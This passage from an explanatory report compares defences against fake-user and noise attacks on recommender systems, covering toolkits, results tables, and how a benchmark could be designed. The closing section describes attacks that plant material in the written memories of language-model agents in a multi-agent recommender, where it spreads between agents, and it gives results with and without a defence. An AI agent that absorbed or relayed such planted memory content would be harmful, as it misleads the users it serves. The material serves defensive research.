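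The team also tested rating prediction, where AUSH raised NeuMF's root mean square error on MovieLens-1M from 0.885 to 0.904 stars, an increase of about 2%. A second comparison gives the errors of four models under AUSH, but for three of them it gives no error on clean data. LightGCN's error of 1.36 stars on CiaoDVD could therefore come from the attack, or LightGCN could predict those ratings badly even without it.

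### Who uses the toolkits

The available signs of adoption are modest. Cheng and colleagues counted each project's GitHub stars as of April 2024. Users star projects to bookmark them, so stars show interest rather than use. RecAD had 21 stars and ARLib had 74, while RecBole had about 3,200. In April 2025, SDLib had 58 stars and 30 forks, which are copies that other people make to work on. Researchers have also continued to share code outside these toolkits. For example, XMUDM's *Shilling Attacks against Recommender Systems* contains a separate framework for comparing Leg-UP with other attacks.

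None of these counts measures how many papers from 2025 and 2026 use the toolkits, but recent papers show that teams haven't adopted a common test. SemanticShield, IndirectAD and *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* all use different combinations of datasets and attack budgets. SemanticShield's datasets include MIND, and IndirectAD's include Steam. RecAD's dataset lists include neither, so both teams would have needed to add their own data even if they had used its code.

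In their 2024 survey of attacks and defences, Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude that SDLib, RecAD and ARLib "fall short of providing comprehensive coverage" of recommendation scenarios and methods, and contrast them with the stronger benchmarks in general recommender research. The judgement carries some weight because five of the survey's seven authors also wrote the paper that introduced ARLib, so they are criticising their own work.

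Developers have pointed out gaps in one another's toolkits. Wang, Gao and colleagues say that a rival called "ADRec", apparently RecAD, has only six attacks, all from before 2021. The RecAD paper, however, tests eight, including Leg-UP from 2022. Cheng and colleagues say that RecAD isn't adapted to implicit feedback, although its README shows a victim model training on it. They also object that ARLib converts attacks designed for ratings into attacks on clicks, which may put those attacks at a disadvantage.

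### What the software leaves open

Providing the code in a library doesn't resolve this last objection, because it concerns the test protocol. With a shared toolkit, two people who select AUSH can run the same procedure, but they still have to choose the data, the number of fake users, the target items, the victim model and the length of the list.

Even identical settings can produce very different attacks on different datasets. In an example from SDLib's README, each fake user's filler items equal 1% of the catalogue. On MovieLens-100K, that is 17 films, far fewer than the 106 an average genuine user has rated. On RecAD's version of Yelp, it is 345 businesses, about 14 times the 24 an average user has reviewed, so a detector could probably catch these accounts by counting reviews.

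SDLib also lets the user supply a test set, hold out any share of users or run cross-validation with any number of parts. These options suit many kinds of research, but two papers could both report "DegreeSAD, run in SDLib" after training the detector on different amounts of data and different attacks.

The software can also change. RecAD's paper lists seven datasets and its README lists 11, but the README leaves out Last.FM and Gowalla, which are in the paper. The README also omits WGAN from its list of attacks. The paper labels WGAN as white-box in the attack results but as grey-box, with 20% of the data, in the detection results. To repeat a RecAD experiment, a researcher would need the code version, the prepared data and the full configuration, as well as the toolkit's name.

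## How the choice of test changes which defence looks best

The choices a toolkit leaves open can decide which defence ranks first. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 defences on MIND, seven against a bandwagon attack and six against random misclicks, and even within this one experiment the best defence changed from one score to the next. They had developed four of the 13 themselves (LLM4Dec, LoRec, PamaCF and PLD).

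### How the main defences work

Many defences change how much each interaction counts during training. If w(u,i) is the weight of the interaction between user u and item i, training minimises

sum over all interactions of w(u,i) × loss(u,i)

Ordinary training gives every interaction a weight of 1. A detector that runs before training, such as LLM4Dec, in effect gives a weight of 0 to everything a flagged user has done. GraphRfi and LoRec look for fake users during training and weight each user's interactions by the estimated probability that the user is genuine. Denoising methods usually weight interactions one by one. T-CE, for example, gives a weight of 0 to those with the highest losses. *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EARD, which multiplies a weight for the interaction by one for the user and one for the item. A click then counts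 for less if that user's other clicks are also hard to predict.

Detectors need some sign of fraud to look for. A common one is rating deviation from mean agreement:

RDMA = average over a user's items of ( |rating − item's average rating| / item's number of ratings )

In the six-film example used for the classic attacks, film F had four genuine ratings averaging 3, and film A had 300 averaging 4. A five-star rating adds 2/4 = 0.5 to the detector's sum for film F but only 1/300 ≈ 0.003 for film A, so an account that promotes an obscure film stands out, but a sincere fan of that film stands out just as much. If the tester has converted the ratings to clicks, every deviation is zero and the detector cannot distinguish fake accounts from genuine ones.

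Adversarial training keeps all the data and makes the task harder. APR, a forerunner of PamaCF, minimises

L(θ) + λ × L(θ + Δ)

where L is the training error, θ stands for the model's parameters, Δ is the shift within a fixed limit that raises the error most, and λ sets how much the second term counts. ADVTrain applies the idea to the order of items in a user's history. APT instead adds extra users of the defender's own, with profiles chosen to lower the training error.

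### One attack, three winners

Zhang and colleagues report the results below for SASRec under the bandwagon attack. Accuracy is NDCG@20, and top output measures how stable lists of 50 recommendations are.

| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Change as published | Target NDCG@20 | Top output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.50 | 6.34 | 2.46% | 0.083 | 60.6% |
| GraphRfi | 6.35 | 6.29 | 0.94% | 0.067 | 69.7% |
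| LLM4Dec | 6.39 | 6.31 | 1.25% | 0.060 | 81.3% |
| LoRec | 6.52 | 6.72 | 3.07% | 0.003 | 76.3% |
| APR | 6.14 | 6.09 | 0.81% | 0.088 | 70.3% |
| ADVTrain | 6.33 | 6.36 | 0.47% | 0.104 | 71.0% |

ADVTrain has the smallest change in accuracy, LoRec has the lowest target score, and LLM4Dec has the most stable lists. A paper that reported only the change in accuracy would rank ADVTrain first and LoRec last, even though LoRec's change was an improvement. LoRec also nearly eliminated the promoted articles, while ADVTrain made them a quarter more prominent than they were with no defence.

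The error margin on ADVTrain's 0.47% is ±1.31, and the margins for APR, GraphRfi and LLM4Dec all overlap with it, so the experiment doesn't clearly show which of the four preserves accuracy best. The margins on the target scores are at most 0.002, so LoRec's success and ADVTrain's failure are both clear, at least for this attack.

ADVTrain probably failed because its designers wanted to protect sequential models from attackers who replace items in real users' histories, not from fake accounts. Zhang and colleagues also point out that many defences assume an attacker who wants to spoil recommendations, whereas most shilling attackers want to sell something.

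The attack also lowered undefended SASRec's accuracy by only 2.46%, so a defence that did nothing would have looked fairly robust by that measure. Weak attacks can make defences look better on target scores too. In RecAD, some simple attacks lowered the target's hit rate even without a defence.

### A different victim model

The same attack on matrix factorization gives another set of rankings.

| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Change as published | Target NDCG@20 | Top output |
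|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.67 | 2.90% | 0.055 | 70.6% |
| GraphRfi | 0.67 | 0.65 | 2.99% | 0.050 | 61.0% |
| LLM4Dec | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32% | 0.025 | 65.1% |
| APR | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.43% | 0.026 | 90.2% |
| APT | 0.65 | 0.63 | 3.08% | 0.046 | 66.5% |
| PamaCF | 0.71 | 0.73 | 2.82% | 0.006 | 96.3% |

PamaCF scores best on everything except the change in accuracy, where it ranks behind LLM4Dec and APR because its accuracy rose. Four of the six rows (PamaCF, no defence, GraphRfi and APT) have the same change of 0.02, which is a gain for PamaCF and a loss for the other three. Their order in that column depends only on the slightly different clean scores by which the change is divided. The percentages also seem to be calculated from scores already rounded to two decimals, so a fall from 0.69 to 0.67 could be anything from about 1.4% to 4.3% before rounding.

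APR more than halved the target score here, but slightly raised it with SASRec. LLM4Dec cut the score by 55% here and by 28% with SASRec, even though it screens users before either model starts training. A reader who knows only that a defence "works on MIND" can't tell whether it will work with their recommender.

The effect of detectors on list stability also reverses between recommender models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that detectors disturb recommendation lists more than adversarial training does because detectors remove users. The matrix factorization results fit this explanation, since both detectors tested made the lists less stable than no defence did. With SASRec, however, all three detectors made the lists more stable, and LLM4Dec produced the most stable lists of any method.

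The accuracy scores are also oddly low. Without corrupted data, matrix factorization scores 0.69 in this attack test and 4.57 in the team's test with random misclicks, although both use MIND and NDCG@20. SASRec scores 6.50 in both, so the gap probably doesn't come from different data. As a result, SASRec looks about nine times as accurate as matrix factorization in the attack results, but only 1.4 times as accurate in the noise results.

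The footnote about long training partly explains the gap. Long training pushed the defences' target scores too low to compare, so the team used the number of epochs (passes through the data) from the paper that introduced APT. Shorter training would lower accuracy, which is consistent with the direction of the gap. The footnote doesn't give the number of epochs for either test, however, and training length may not explain the whole sixfold difference. The two tests took their settings from different earlier papers, so they may also differ in loss function or learning rate.

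The footnote also suggests that this attack is much less threatening to a fully trained model. The rankings above apply to a recommender less than a sixth as accurate as the same team's matrix factorization elsewhere, and few platforms would deploy it. PamaCF may well keep its lead after longer training, but these results don't show whether it would.

### Losing less by starting lower

The rankings in the survey's noise test also depend on the score. The table shows some of the results with 10% random misclicks. ADT is the training approach behind T-CE and R-CE. DeCA trains more than one model and treats the interactions they disagree about as suspect.

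| Victim model | Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy with misclicks | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | None | 4.57 | 3.55 | 22.32% |
| Matrix factorization | R1 | 4.01 | 3.29 | 17.96% |
| Matrix factorization | DeCA | 5.19 | 4.21 | 18.88% |
| Matrix factorization | PLD | 5.24 | 4.76 | 9.16% |
| SASRec | None | 6.50 | 5.46 | 16.00% |
| SASRec | R1 | 5.78 | 5.19 | 10.21% |
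| SASRec | ADT | 6.00 | 5.49 | 8.50% |
| SASRec | PLD | 6.60 | 6.08 | 7.88% |

R1 lowered the relative loss of both matrix factorization and SASRec, but it made their recommendations worse with and without misclicks. For matrix factorization, R1 ranks above DeCA on relative loss, although DeCA's recommendations on the noisy data were 28% more accurate.

ADT nearly halved SASRec's relative loss of accuracy, but almost all of this apparent gain in robustness came from lower accuracy on clean data. SASRec's accuracy with misclicks was 5.49 with ADT and 5.46 with no defence, a difference much smaller than the margins on those scores, which are at least 0.30.

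PLD has the best relative loss and the best accuracy with misclicks for both models, so its lead here doesn't depend on which measure is used, though it may depend on the type of noise. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Denoising Implicit Feedback for Robust Recommender System*, designed PLD to compare an interaction's training loss only with the same user's other losses, because some people are harder to predict than others. At each training step, it picks a few of the user's items at random and favours those with low losses.

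One experiment added 30% noise to the MIND dataset and measured how far the losses of noisy and original interactions overlapped. With LightGCN trained on the Bayesian personalized ranking loss, 19.58% of the original interactions fell in the overlap when all users were pooled, and 4.28% did when each user was treated separately. With binary cross-entropy, the loss that the T-CE defence modifies, the pooled figure was 11.86%. The choice of training loss therefore affects how easy the noise is to find, even before any defence is applied.

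Low-rated choices often stand out less from a user's habits than random clicks do, so PLD might do worse on data where "noise" means low ratings. Liu and colleagues tested EARD on data of that kind.

### How good was the undefended model?

The EARD paper reports much worse results for defences that did well in the survey. DeCA raised matrix factorization's accuracy on MIND in the survey, with or without added misclicks, but in the EARD paper's tests it lowered Recall@50 in all nine combinations of three datasets and three recommenders. On Yelp, it reduced GMF's Recall@50 from 10.20% to 4.66%. PLD and BOD, which learns a weight for each interaction, scored below the undefended model in eight of the nine combinations.

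PLD scores between 1.7% and 3.3% higher than BOD in all 36 combinations of dataset, recommender and metric. The two methods work quite differently, and no other pair in the comparison has nearly so regular a gap. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, so somebody should repeat those runs before anyone relies on them. DeCA's poor results have some independent support. *Learning Robust Recommenders from Noisy Implicit Feedback via GMM-Weighted Bayesian Transition Matrix*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), also found that DeCA made GMF worse on Yelp, lowering Recall@50 from 8.59% to 7.59%.

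The dataset, noise and victim model all differ between the survey and these papers, so any of them could explain the reversal. T-CE is easier to compare because several teams have tested it with GMF on what appear to be the same versions of Yelp and Amazon-book. The table gives Recall@50.

| Dataset | Test by | No defence | T-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-book | Wang, Feng and colleagues, who proposed T-CE | 6.1% | 7.1% |
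| Amazon-book | Liu and colleagues | 8.51% | 7.38% |
| Yelp | Zeng, Lu and Zhang | 8.57% | 8.85% |
| Yelp | Liu and colleagues | 10.20% | 9.00% |

T-CE scores about the same in each team's tests, but the undefended model's score differs enough to change whether T-CE looks helpful or harmful. This may be because Liu and colleagues trained the undefended model better.

The test sets may also differ. Liu and colleagues say they count ratings of 3 or below as noise and leave them out of the test set, while the other two teams count only ratings below 3 as noise. But about 16% of Yelp interactions are labelled as noise under both descriptions, so one description is probably wrong and the test sets may be the same.

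Tuning can inflate the results of a new method as well as an old one. Liu and colleagues tuned EARD's two settings for their own datasets but ran the competing methods with the "best reported configurations", which may have suited other data. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the Recall@50 of each is normally distributed across settings, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A researcher who tries 20 settings for one method and keeps the best will report about 10.9% on average. The other method, run once, will average 10%, so the first will show a relative improvement of about 9% only because more settings were tried.

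Recommender researchers have known about this problem for years. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, for the finding that simpler recommenders can match more complex ones when the evaluation is fair. Latifi and colleagues' comparison of nearest-neighbour methods with BERT4Rec supported this finding, and *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* still warned about weak baselines and poor tuning in 2026. None of this proves that a particular defence leads because of tuning. Testing that would require giving every method the same tuning search and running the comparison again.

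The 2026 paper by Li and colleagues includes an example of how a weak baseline can affect results. Their method, RGBT, estimates how likely each true preference is to have been recorded as something else, then corrects the training for those errors instead of discarding data. They tested it with six recommenders. Without a defence, the graph-based model XSimGCL had by far the highest Recall@50 of the six on Yelp (16.68%) and by far the lowest on MovieLens (6.77%, when the other five scored between 18% and 20%).

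On MovieLens, RGBT more than tripled XSimGCL's score, to 21.46%, but raised LightGCN's by only about a tenth. DeCA raised XSimGCL's score to 17.84% and lowered the scores of all five other recommenders. Both methods may suit XSimGCL. But XSimGCL does so well on one dataset and so badly on another that it may just have had poor settings, in which case almost any change to its training could help.

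### Three recent papers side by side

SemanticShield, EARD and RGBT all protect recommenders from unreliable training data, and all three have tests on MovieLens. The rest of the set-up differs.

| | SemanticShield (2025) | EARD (2025) | RGBT (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Fake users | Low-rated interactions | Low-rated or briefly read items |
| Other datasets | MIND, Amazon clothing | Yelp, Amazon-book | Yelp, Adressa |
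| Corruption added | Six attacks, plus two unseen in training | None | None in the main test; 10% to 40% of ratings changed in a separate one |
| Victim models | LightGCN | GMF, NeuMF, CDAE | GMF, NeuMF, CDAE, NGCF, LightGCN, XSimGCL |
| Correct answers on MovieLens | Films the user rated | Films rated 4 or 5 | Films rated 5 |
| Rival methods | Four detectors and a larger language model | Seven methods, including T-CE, DeCA and PLD | Methods including T-CE, DeCA and SGDL |
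| Main scores | Detection and false alarm rates | Recall and NDCG at 50 and 100 | Recall and NDCG at 10 and 50 |

SemanticShield's results can't be combined with those of the other two, because it wasn't compared with any of the same rival methods and its main scores measure detection.

EARD and RGBT look more comparable, because both teams tested GMF on Yelp and compared their results with DeCA's. EARD raised GMF's Recall@50 from 10.20% to 13.75%, a gain of 35%, and RGBT raised it from 8.59% to 10.68%, a gain of 24%. But EARD scored 2.9 times as high as DeCA, while RGBT scored only 1.4 times as high. EARD's modest advantage over RGBT becomes much larger when DeCA is the reference point, because DeCA did much worse in the EARD paper.

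The MovieLens scores are even further apart. Undefended GMF has a Recall@50 of 39.67% in the EARD paper and 19.87% in the RGBT paper. Different rules for what counts as a correct recommendation could explain some of the gap, and the teams may have used different versions of the dataset. Averaging the two papers' gains would mix these differences with the effect of the defences.

Changing the dataset can reverse the ranking of two defences even when one team runs every test the same way. In the SemanticShield paper, Li and colleagues tested two older detectors, CBS and GAGE, against six attacks. On MovieLens-1M, CBS caught 95% of the fake users on average and GAGE caught 40%. On Amazon clothing, GAGE caught 89% and CBS caught 77%. But GAGE also flagged 6.5% of the genuine clothing customers, compared with 1.8% for CBS. With 10,560 genuine users, that is about 680 people wrongly flagged instead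 of 190, so an operator might still prefer CBS.

### What a platform engineer can still learn

The top method in any of these tables may not be the best on an engineer's own platform, but the papers can help them draw up a shortlist. For someone who runs a sequential news recommender and worries about promoted articles, LoRec's cut in the target score from 0.083 to 0.003 matters more than any method's change in accuracy. That result comes from one attack in a test by LoRec's own developers, so it justifies little more than a trial.

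DGA-MFCA, another detector in the SemanticShield paper, caught every fake user in a random attack on MovieLens-1M but none on MIND or Amazon clothing. That result alone is reason enough not to rely on the method without testing it locally. Failures like this are often more informative than successes, because a detector that scores well on three public datasets could still fail on a fourth.

The undefended model's score matters as much as the best defended score. If another paper reports a much better score for the same undefended model on the same data, the defence's reported gain may come partly from compensating for poor training. An engineer whose recommender is already well tuned should expect a smaller gain.

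Results for running time and memory use probably carry over to other tests better than accuracy results, since they depend more on how a method works than on the noise. In the survey's noise test with matrix factorization, PLD made each epoch about 8% slower, while BOD made it take 2.4 times as long. Liu and colleagues report that GMF on Yelp needed 1,232 MB of graphics memory without a defence, 1,330 MB with EARD and 4,050 MB with DeCA. Even these figures need checking, because DeCA's reported peak for NeuMF on Amazon-book is about 34 GB, more than the 24 GB on a standard version of the graphics card that the team used.

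When trying one of these methods, it also helps to compare the formulas with the code. EARD is supposed to give the most weight to users with the lowest average loss, but the published formula ranks users from lowest loss to highest and gives more weight to those later in the ranking. An engineer who implemented it as written would give the most weight to the least reliable users.

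## What an agreed benchmark would need, and the case against a fixed one

A benchmark could settle in advance many of the choices that now change which defence looks best. It would have to specify the data, the attack budget and the metrics, which existing toolkits leave testers to choose. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers and graph models already have shared benchmarks. Recommender researchers can learn from their experience, partly because some defences that did well in standard tests failed against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

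### A minimum specification

Organisers would start by publishing the prepared data files, with a version number and the training, validation and test splits. Naming a dataset isn't enough, because "Last.FM" and "MovieLens-1M" can each refer to several versions of the data. The files should keep dates and ratings, even if many entrants ignore them, because sequential models and some detectors need them.

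The organisers would also publish copies of the training file with fake users or noise already added, so that every team tests against the same data. Teams that each simulate their own "bandwagon attack" may produce very different profiles. Each copy needs a record of the target items, the number of fake accounts, the clicks per account and what the attacker was assumed to know. There should be copies for several attack sizes, because a small attack may do no measurable damage and a large one may be unrealistic.

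Every result needs to be compared with an undefended model tuned with as many trials as the defences. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises the main image benchmark for leaving out such models. Accuracy, the target items' hit rate and the stability of the recommendation lists need separate scores, since a defence can improve one and damage another. Entrants should repeat each run, including those on uncorrupted data, with different random starting values to show how much the results vary by chance. The organisers would keep some attacks hidden until entrants have submitted their code.

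### An illustrative entry

The entry below is an illustration. The size of MovieLens-1M is real, but the defence and all of its results are invented.

| Part of the entry | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Base data | MovieLens-1M, benchmark version 1.0, with 6,040 users and every rating counted as a click |
| Split | First 70% of each user's clicks for training, next 10% for tuning, last 20% for testing |
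| Victim model | LightGCN |
| Tuning | 20 trials with the defence and 20 without |
| Target items | Five unpopular films, all clicked by every fake account |
| Budgets | 6, 60 and 302 fake accounts, with 116 clicks each |
| Attacker knowledge | All of the training data or 10% of it |
| Attacks | Four published, two hidden and one adaptive |
| Repeats | Five runs per setting |

The next table shows invented results for the budget of 60 accounts, with one attack of each kind. List overlap is the Jaccard similarity between a user's new list and their list from an earlier run on uncorrupted data.

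| Training data | NDCG@20, no defence | NDCG@20, defended | Target HR@20, no defence | Target HR@20, defended | List overlap, no defence | List overlap, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.300 | 0.294 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Published attack | 0.297 | 0.293 | 4.0% | 1.2% | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Hidden attack | 0.298 | 0.292 | 3.5% | 2.1% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Adaptive attack | 0.297 | 0.290 | 4.6% | 3.4% | 0.60 | 0.62 |

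Under the published attack, the target hit rate is 3 percentage points above the undefended model's normal 1.0% without a defence and 0.2 points above it with one, which is a robustness improvement of 0.93. The improvement is 0.56 for the hidden attack and 0.33 for the adaptive one. If a paper tested only the published attack, this defence would look like an almost complete solution.

In the uncorrupted row, the defence lowers accuracy by 2%. It barely changes the targets' normal audience, so it isn't succeeding by hiding unpopular films. Retraining alone also changes the lists, because the overlap is only 0.70 without any corruption. The published attack therefore accounts for the fall from 0.70 to 0.61, not the whole gap between 0.61 and 1.

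### Two precedents

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tests whether an attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels very slightly. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) covers models that classify the points in a network, for example by sorting the papers in a citation network by subject.

| | RobustBench | Graph Robustness Benchmark |
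|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | Everything about the model | The network, but not the model or its defence |
| What the attacker may change | Each pixel by a small fixed amount, or the whole image within a fixed distance | A limited number of links, or a limited number of added points |
| When the attack happens | After training | After training |
| How researchers enter | Public paper and trained model, which the organisers test themselves | Online form, with rules for reproducing results |
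| Adaptive attacks | Organisers and outsiders can add them | Not part of the standard test |

RobustBench's main score is robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still labels correctly after every attack in the test. The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the model still labels correctly. Croce and colleagues excluded models whose output doesn't respond to small changes in the input, models that make random choices, and models that solve an optimisation problem for every prediction. These features often make the usual attacks fail without making the model much more robust.

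AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One model's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues gave one of the four attacks 30 random starts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%. That attack doesn't use the model's internal workings, so its success suggested that the attacks that do had not worked properly. The software now warns users when it detects this pattern, and the leaderboard shows the worst known result alongside AutoAttack's.

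The Graph Robustness Benchmark ranks defences by an average that favours the most damaging attacks. If the n accuracy scores run from lowest to highest, the weight of the score in place i is

weight = (1/i²) / (1/1² + 1/2² + … + 1/n²)

With five attacks and one test without an attack, the lowest score gets 67% of the weight and the next lowest 17%, so several good results can't make up for one very bad one. Zheng and colleagues also divided the test points into easy, medium and hard groups by their number of links, because points with few links are easier to influence. A recommender benchmark could group items by their number of genuine interactions for the same reason.

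Nearly six years after RobustBench appeared, *VanillaBench* still describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Its lack of undefended models matters, though, because Croce and colleagues found that all the highly robust models labelled ordinary images noticeably less accurately than normally trained ones. A leaderboard that compares robust models only with one another doesn't show the full loss of accuracy.

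Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) made a more serious criticism of the graph benchmark in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, pointing out that it covered only transfer attacks, which an attacker designs against one model and uses on another. They designed new attacks against seven popular defences, including all three specialised defences that Zheng and colleagues had used as baselines. Measured robustness fell by 40% on average compared with the usual tests, and almost half of the defences did worse than a well-tuned undefended model. These attackers knew everything about the model, so the results don't overturn the benchmark's rankings for attackers who know less.

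### Why published fake users can't test an adaptive attacker

An adaptive attacker studies the defence before choosing the fake profiles. The profiles in a published file were complete before the defence existed, so they can't respond to it. For a defence D and a published set of fake users P within the budget,

damage(D, P) ≤ largest damage(D, F) for any set of fake users F within the budget

Tests on the published set can therefore prove that a defence is weak but not that it is strong, because they give only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do.

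Suppose a detector removes every account with more than a third of its clicks on obscure films. If obscure films make up 40% of the clicks in each published fake profile, the detector catches them all. An attacker who knows the rule can reduce the share to 30%, and the detector will catch none of the new profiles. Keeping a benchmark's fake users hidden prevents entrants from tuning a defence to them, but it still doesn't test the detector against an attacker who adapts to it, because the organisers created those users without knowing about the detector.

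Mujkanovic and colleagues make the same point about their own data. They published the altered networks from their attacks as a basic test for new defences, but warn that a defence that passes still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. One of the seven defences, SVD-GCN, would have passed part of the test if the collection had left out the networks designed against it. Yet an attack designed for SVD-GCN reduced its accuracy on one dataset to below 24% by changing 2% of the links. *GPromptShield* (2026), which introduces a newer graph defence, uses this collection of about 2,700 networks. The collection is a useful shared minimum, but it includes no networks designed to defeat GPromptShield.

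Testing a defence against an adaptive attacker means searching for new fake profiles that can beat that defence. Detectors make this search difficult because they either keep or remove an account, so a small change to a profile usually has no effect and doesn't show which changes would help. Mujkanovic and colleagues dealt with similar obstacles by replacing the part of a defence that caused them with a smoother approximation during the search, then restoring the full defence for the final test. RobustBench excludes many models with such obstacles, but a recommender benchmark that did the same would lose many of the detectors it was meant to compare.

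Somebody also has to design the attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to find a first successful attack on one defence and three days to find one on SVD-GCN. They argue that researchers who propose a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it, but those researchers have little incentive to try hard. RobustML, an earlier image project, relied entirely on evaluations from the community, and Croce and colleagues report that too few arrived. A recommender benchmark could require an adaptive attack with each entry, invite outsiders to improve on that attack, and publish the entry's worst result.

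Few real fraudsters will know a defence in such detail, so results against less informed attackers are still useful to a platform. But Zheng and colleagues warn against assuming that a defence can stay completely secret.

### Why recommenders are harder

Neither precedent includes corrupted training data in its standard test. RobustBench can load a trained image classifier and attack it repeatedly. A poisoning attack does its damage during training, so it can't be tested on a recommender that has already been trained. Entrants would have to submit their training code, and the organisers would have to run it on every corrupted file.

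The illustrative entry has 36 combinations of published or hidden attack, budget and attacker knowledge, plus the uncorrupted data. Running each of these five times takes 185 training runs. With three datasets and two victim models, one defence needs 1,110 runs. At an hour each, they would occupy one machine for 46 days, not counting tuning or adaptive attacks. Organisers could run every setting once and repeat only the most damaging ones, though they might miss an attack whose effect varies a lot between runs.

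The worst case is also harder to calculate for a recommender than for an image classifier. AutoAttack can fool a classifier on one image with its first attack and on another with its fourth, then count both as failures, because each image is attacked separately. In a recommender, one set of fake users affects everybody. If one set puts film E on Ben's list and another puts it on Ana's, an attacker who can use only one set can't necessarily reach both. The organisers therefore have to find the single set that does the most damage across all users, rather than add up the worst result for each user.

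RobustBench limits changes to images to amounts that should leave the correct label the same, and researchers can check this by looking at the pictures. Zheng and colleagues argue that such a limit makes little sense for poisoned training data. A defender who had the original data would train on it, and without it has nothing to compare the corrupted version with. The limit on fake users has to come from something else, such as the cost of opening accounts, which differs between platforms and isn't public.

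If a benchmark publishes results for several budgets, researchers don't have to agree on one. Zheng and colleagues found that graph methods ranked nearly the same at different budgets, so they thought it reasonable to fix one for the leaderboard. A recommender benchmark could also fix one budget if its rankings were equally stable.

### Four objections

If everyone uses the same test, researchers will learn to pass it, even without cheating, by keeping the ideas that raise the score and dropping the others. After a few years, the leading defence may be the one that best fits the test's five films and four attacks. There are signs of this in other fields. Croce and colleagues warn that some image attacks may already be too closely fitted to two popular models, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the success of graph defences depended on which of two standard datasets they used.

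Hidden attacks that change every year would make such tuning harder. The organisers could publish each old set when they replace it and run a few reference defences on both sets to show whether the new one is more difficult. But if the base data are public, as MovieLens-1M is, an entrant could still find the hidden attacks by comparing the corrupted file with the original and flagging every added account. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar flaw in a 2020 graph competition, where defenders could memorise the genuine points and pick out the added ones. A hidden recommender test would need unpublished records from genuine users.

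A fixed benchmark also goes out of date. A platform would learn little about attacks that use language models to write reviews from a benchmark built around the classic shilling attacks, and researchers might keep using it because paper reviewers expect the results. Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if a better standard attack becomes available that needs a similar amount of computation. The same policy could work for recommenders if the organisers keep the code for old entries so they can run it against new attacks, though each update would require more training.

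The third objection is that a single ranking means little across different services. News articles go out of date within days and readers leave only clicks, whereas shops sell the same product for years and collect reviews. Even within graph research, Zheng and colleagues found that rankings differed between datasets. Separate tracks for news, shopping and films would address much of this problem, provided nobody averages the results to name an overall winner. But the tracks would also divide a small research community, and some might attract too few entries to be useful.

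Finally, a benchmark could help attackers. Labelled examples of real fraud would show them which accounts a platform had caught and let them infer which methods still worked. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that publishing attack methods may expose systems to more threats, but argue that it also helps researchers build better defences. That argument is fairly convincing for simulated attacks on old film ratings, since much of the code is already public, but weaker for a platform's own fraud records, which attackers couldn't otherwise see.

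Controlled access might let researchers use those records safely. They would send their code to the platform or a trusted institution, which would run it and return only overall scores. The host would have to strictly limit the number of submissions, because someone who could change one account at a time and resubmit might work out its label from the change in score. Outsiders would also have to trust results they couldn't check, and the labels would still include only the fraud the platform had found. Neither RobustBench nor the Graph Robustness Benchmark relies on secret attacks or restricted data, so they offer no direct precedent for either proposal.

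### Recommenders made of agents

A good benchmark for LightGCN may not suit newer recommenders based on language models. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 200 studies and found that evaluation methods remain highly fragmented.

*AgentRecBench* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a shared test for recommenders in which a language model acts as an agent, looking up users, products and reviews before it ranks the options. It uses Yelp, Goodreads and Amazon data and covers ordinary recommendations, changing interests, and new users or items, but none of these scenarios includes an attack or added noise. A related competition attracted 295 teams and more than 1,400 submissions in 37 days, so researchers will take part in a shared test when one is available.

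AgentRecBench also shows why baselines matter. Each agent ranks 20 items, one of which is correct, and the score is the average of HR@1, HR@3 and HR@5. Random guessing would score

(5% + 15% + 25%) / 3 = 15%

Matrix factorization and LightGCN both score exactly 15.0% on every dataset in the main test. Shang and colleagues explain that they reported a "mean prediction" for both models because neither could learn from such sparse data. So when the agents beat these baselines on Amazon, they only beat guessing. On Yelp, every agent scored below 8%, which is worse than guessing and may point to a fault in the set-up.

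In the test of changing interests, LightGCN, one of the two older models, scored 68.9% with one week of Yelp data, while the best agent using the Qwen language model scored 9.0%. These results don't support the paper's general claim that agents are superior, although the best agents did much better than the older models on Goodreads.

Shang and colleagues tested single agents, but some newer systems connect many agents. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* studied one in which every user and every film has its own agent with a written memory. The agents update their memories after each interaction, so a planted idea can spread from one to another without retraining. A file of fake clicks wouldn't test this kind of attack.

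The study used 100 users from MovieLens-100K, and the attacker controlled a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the film agents. The table shows the share of the remaining agents whose memories contained the planted material, with and without G-Safeguard, a defence that tries to identify and isolate the attackers.

| Films each user considers per turn | Users, no defence | Users, defended | Films, no defence | Films, defended |
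|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6% | 3.3% | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 32.2% | 5.9% | 62.5% | 47.4% |
| 3 | 30.3% | 5.3% | 75.0% | 50.0% |

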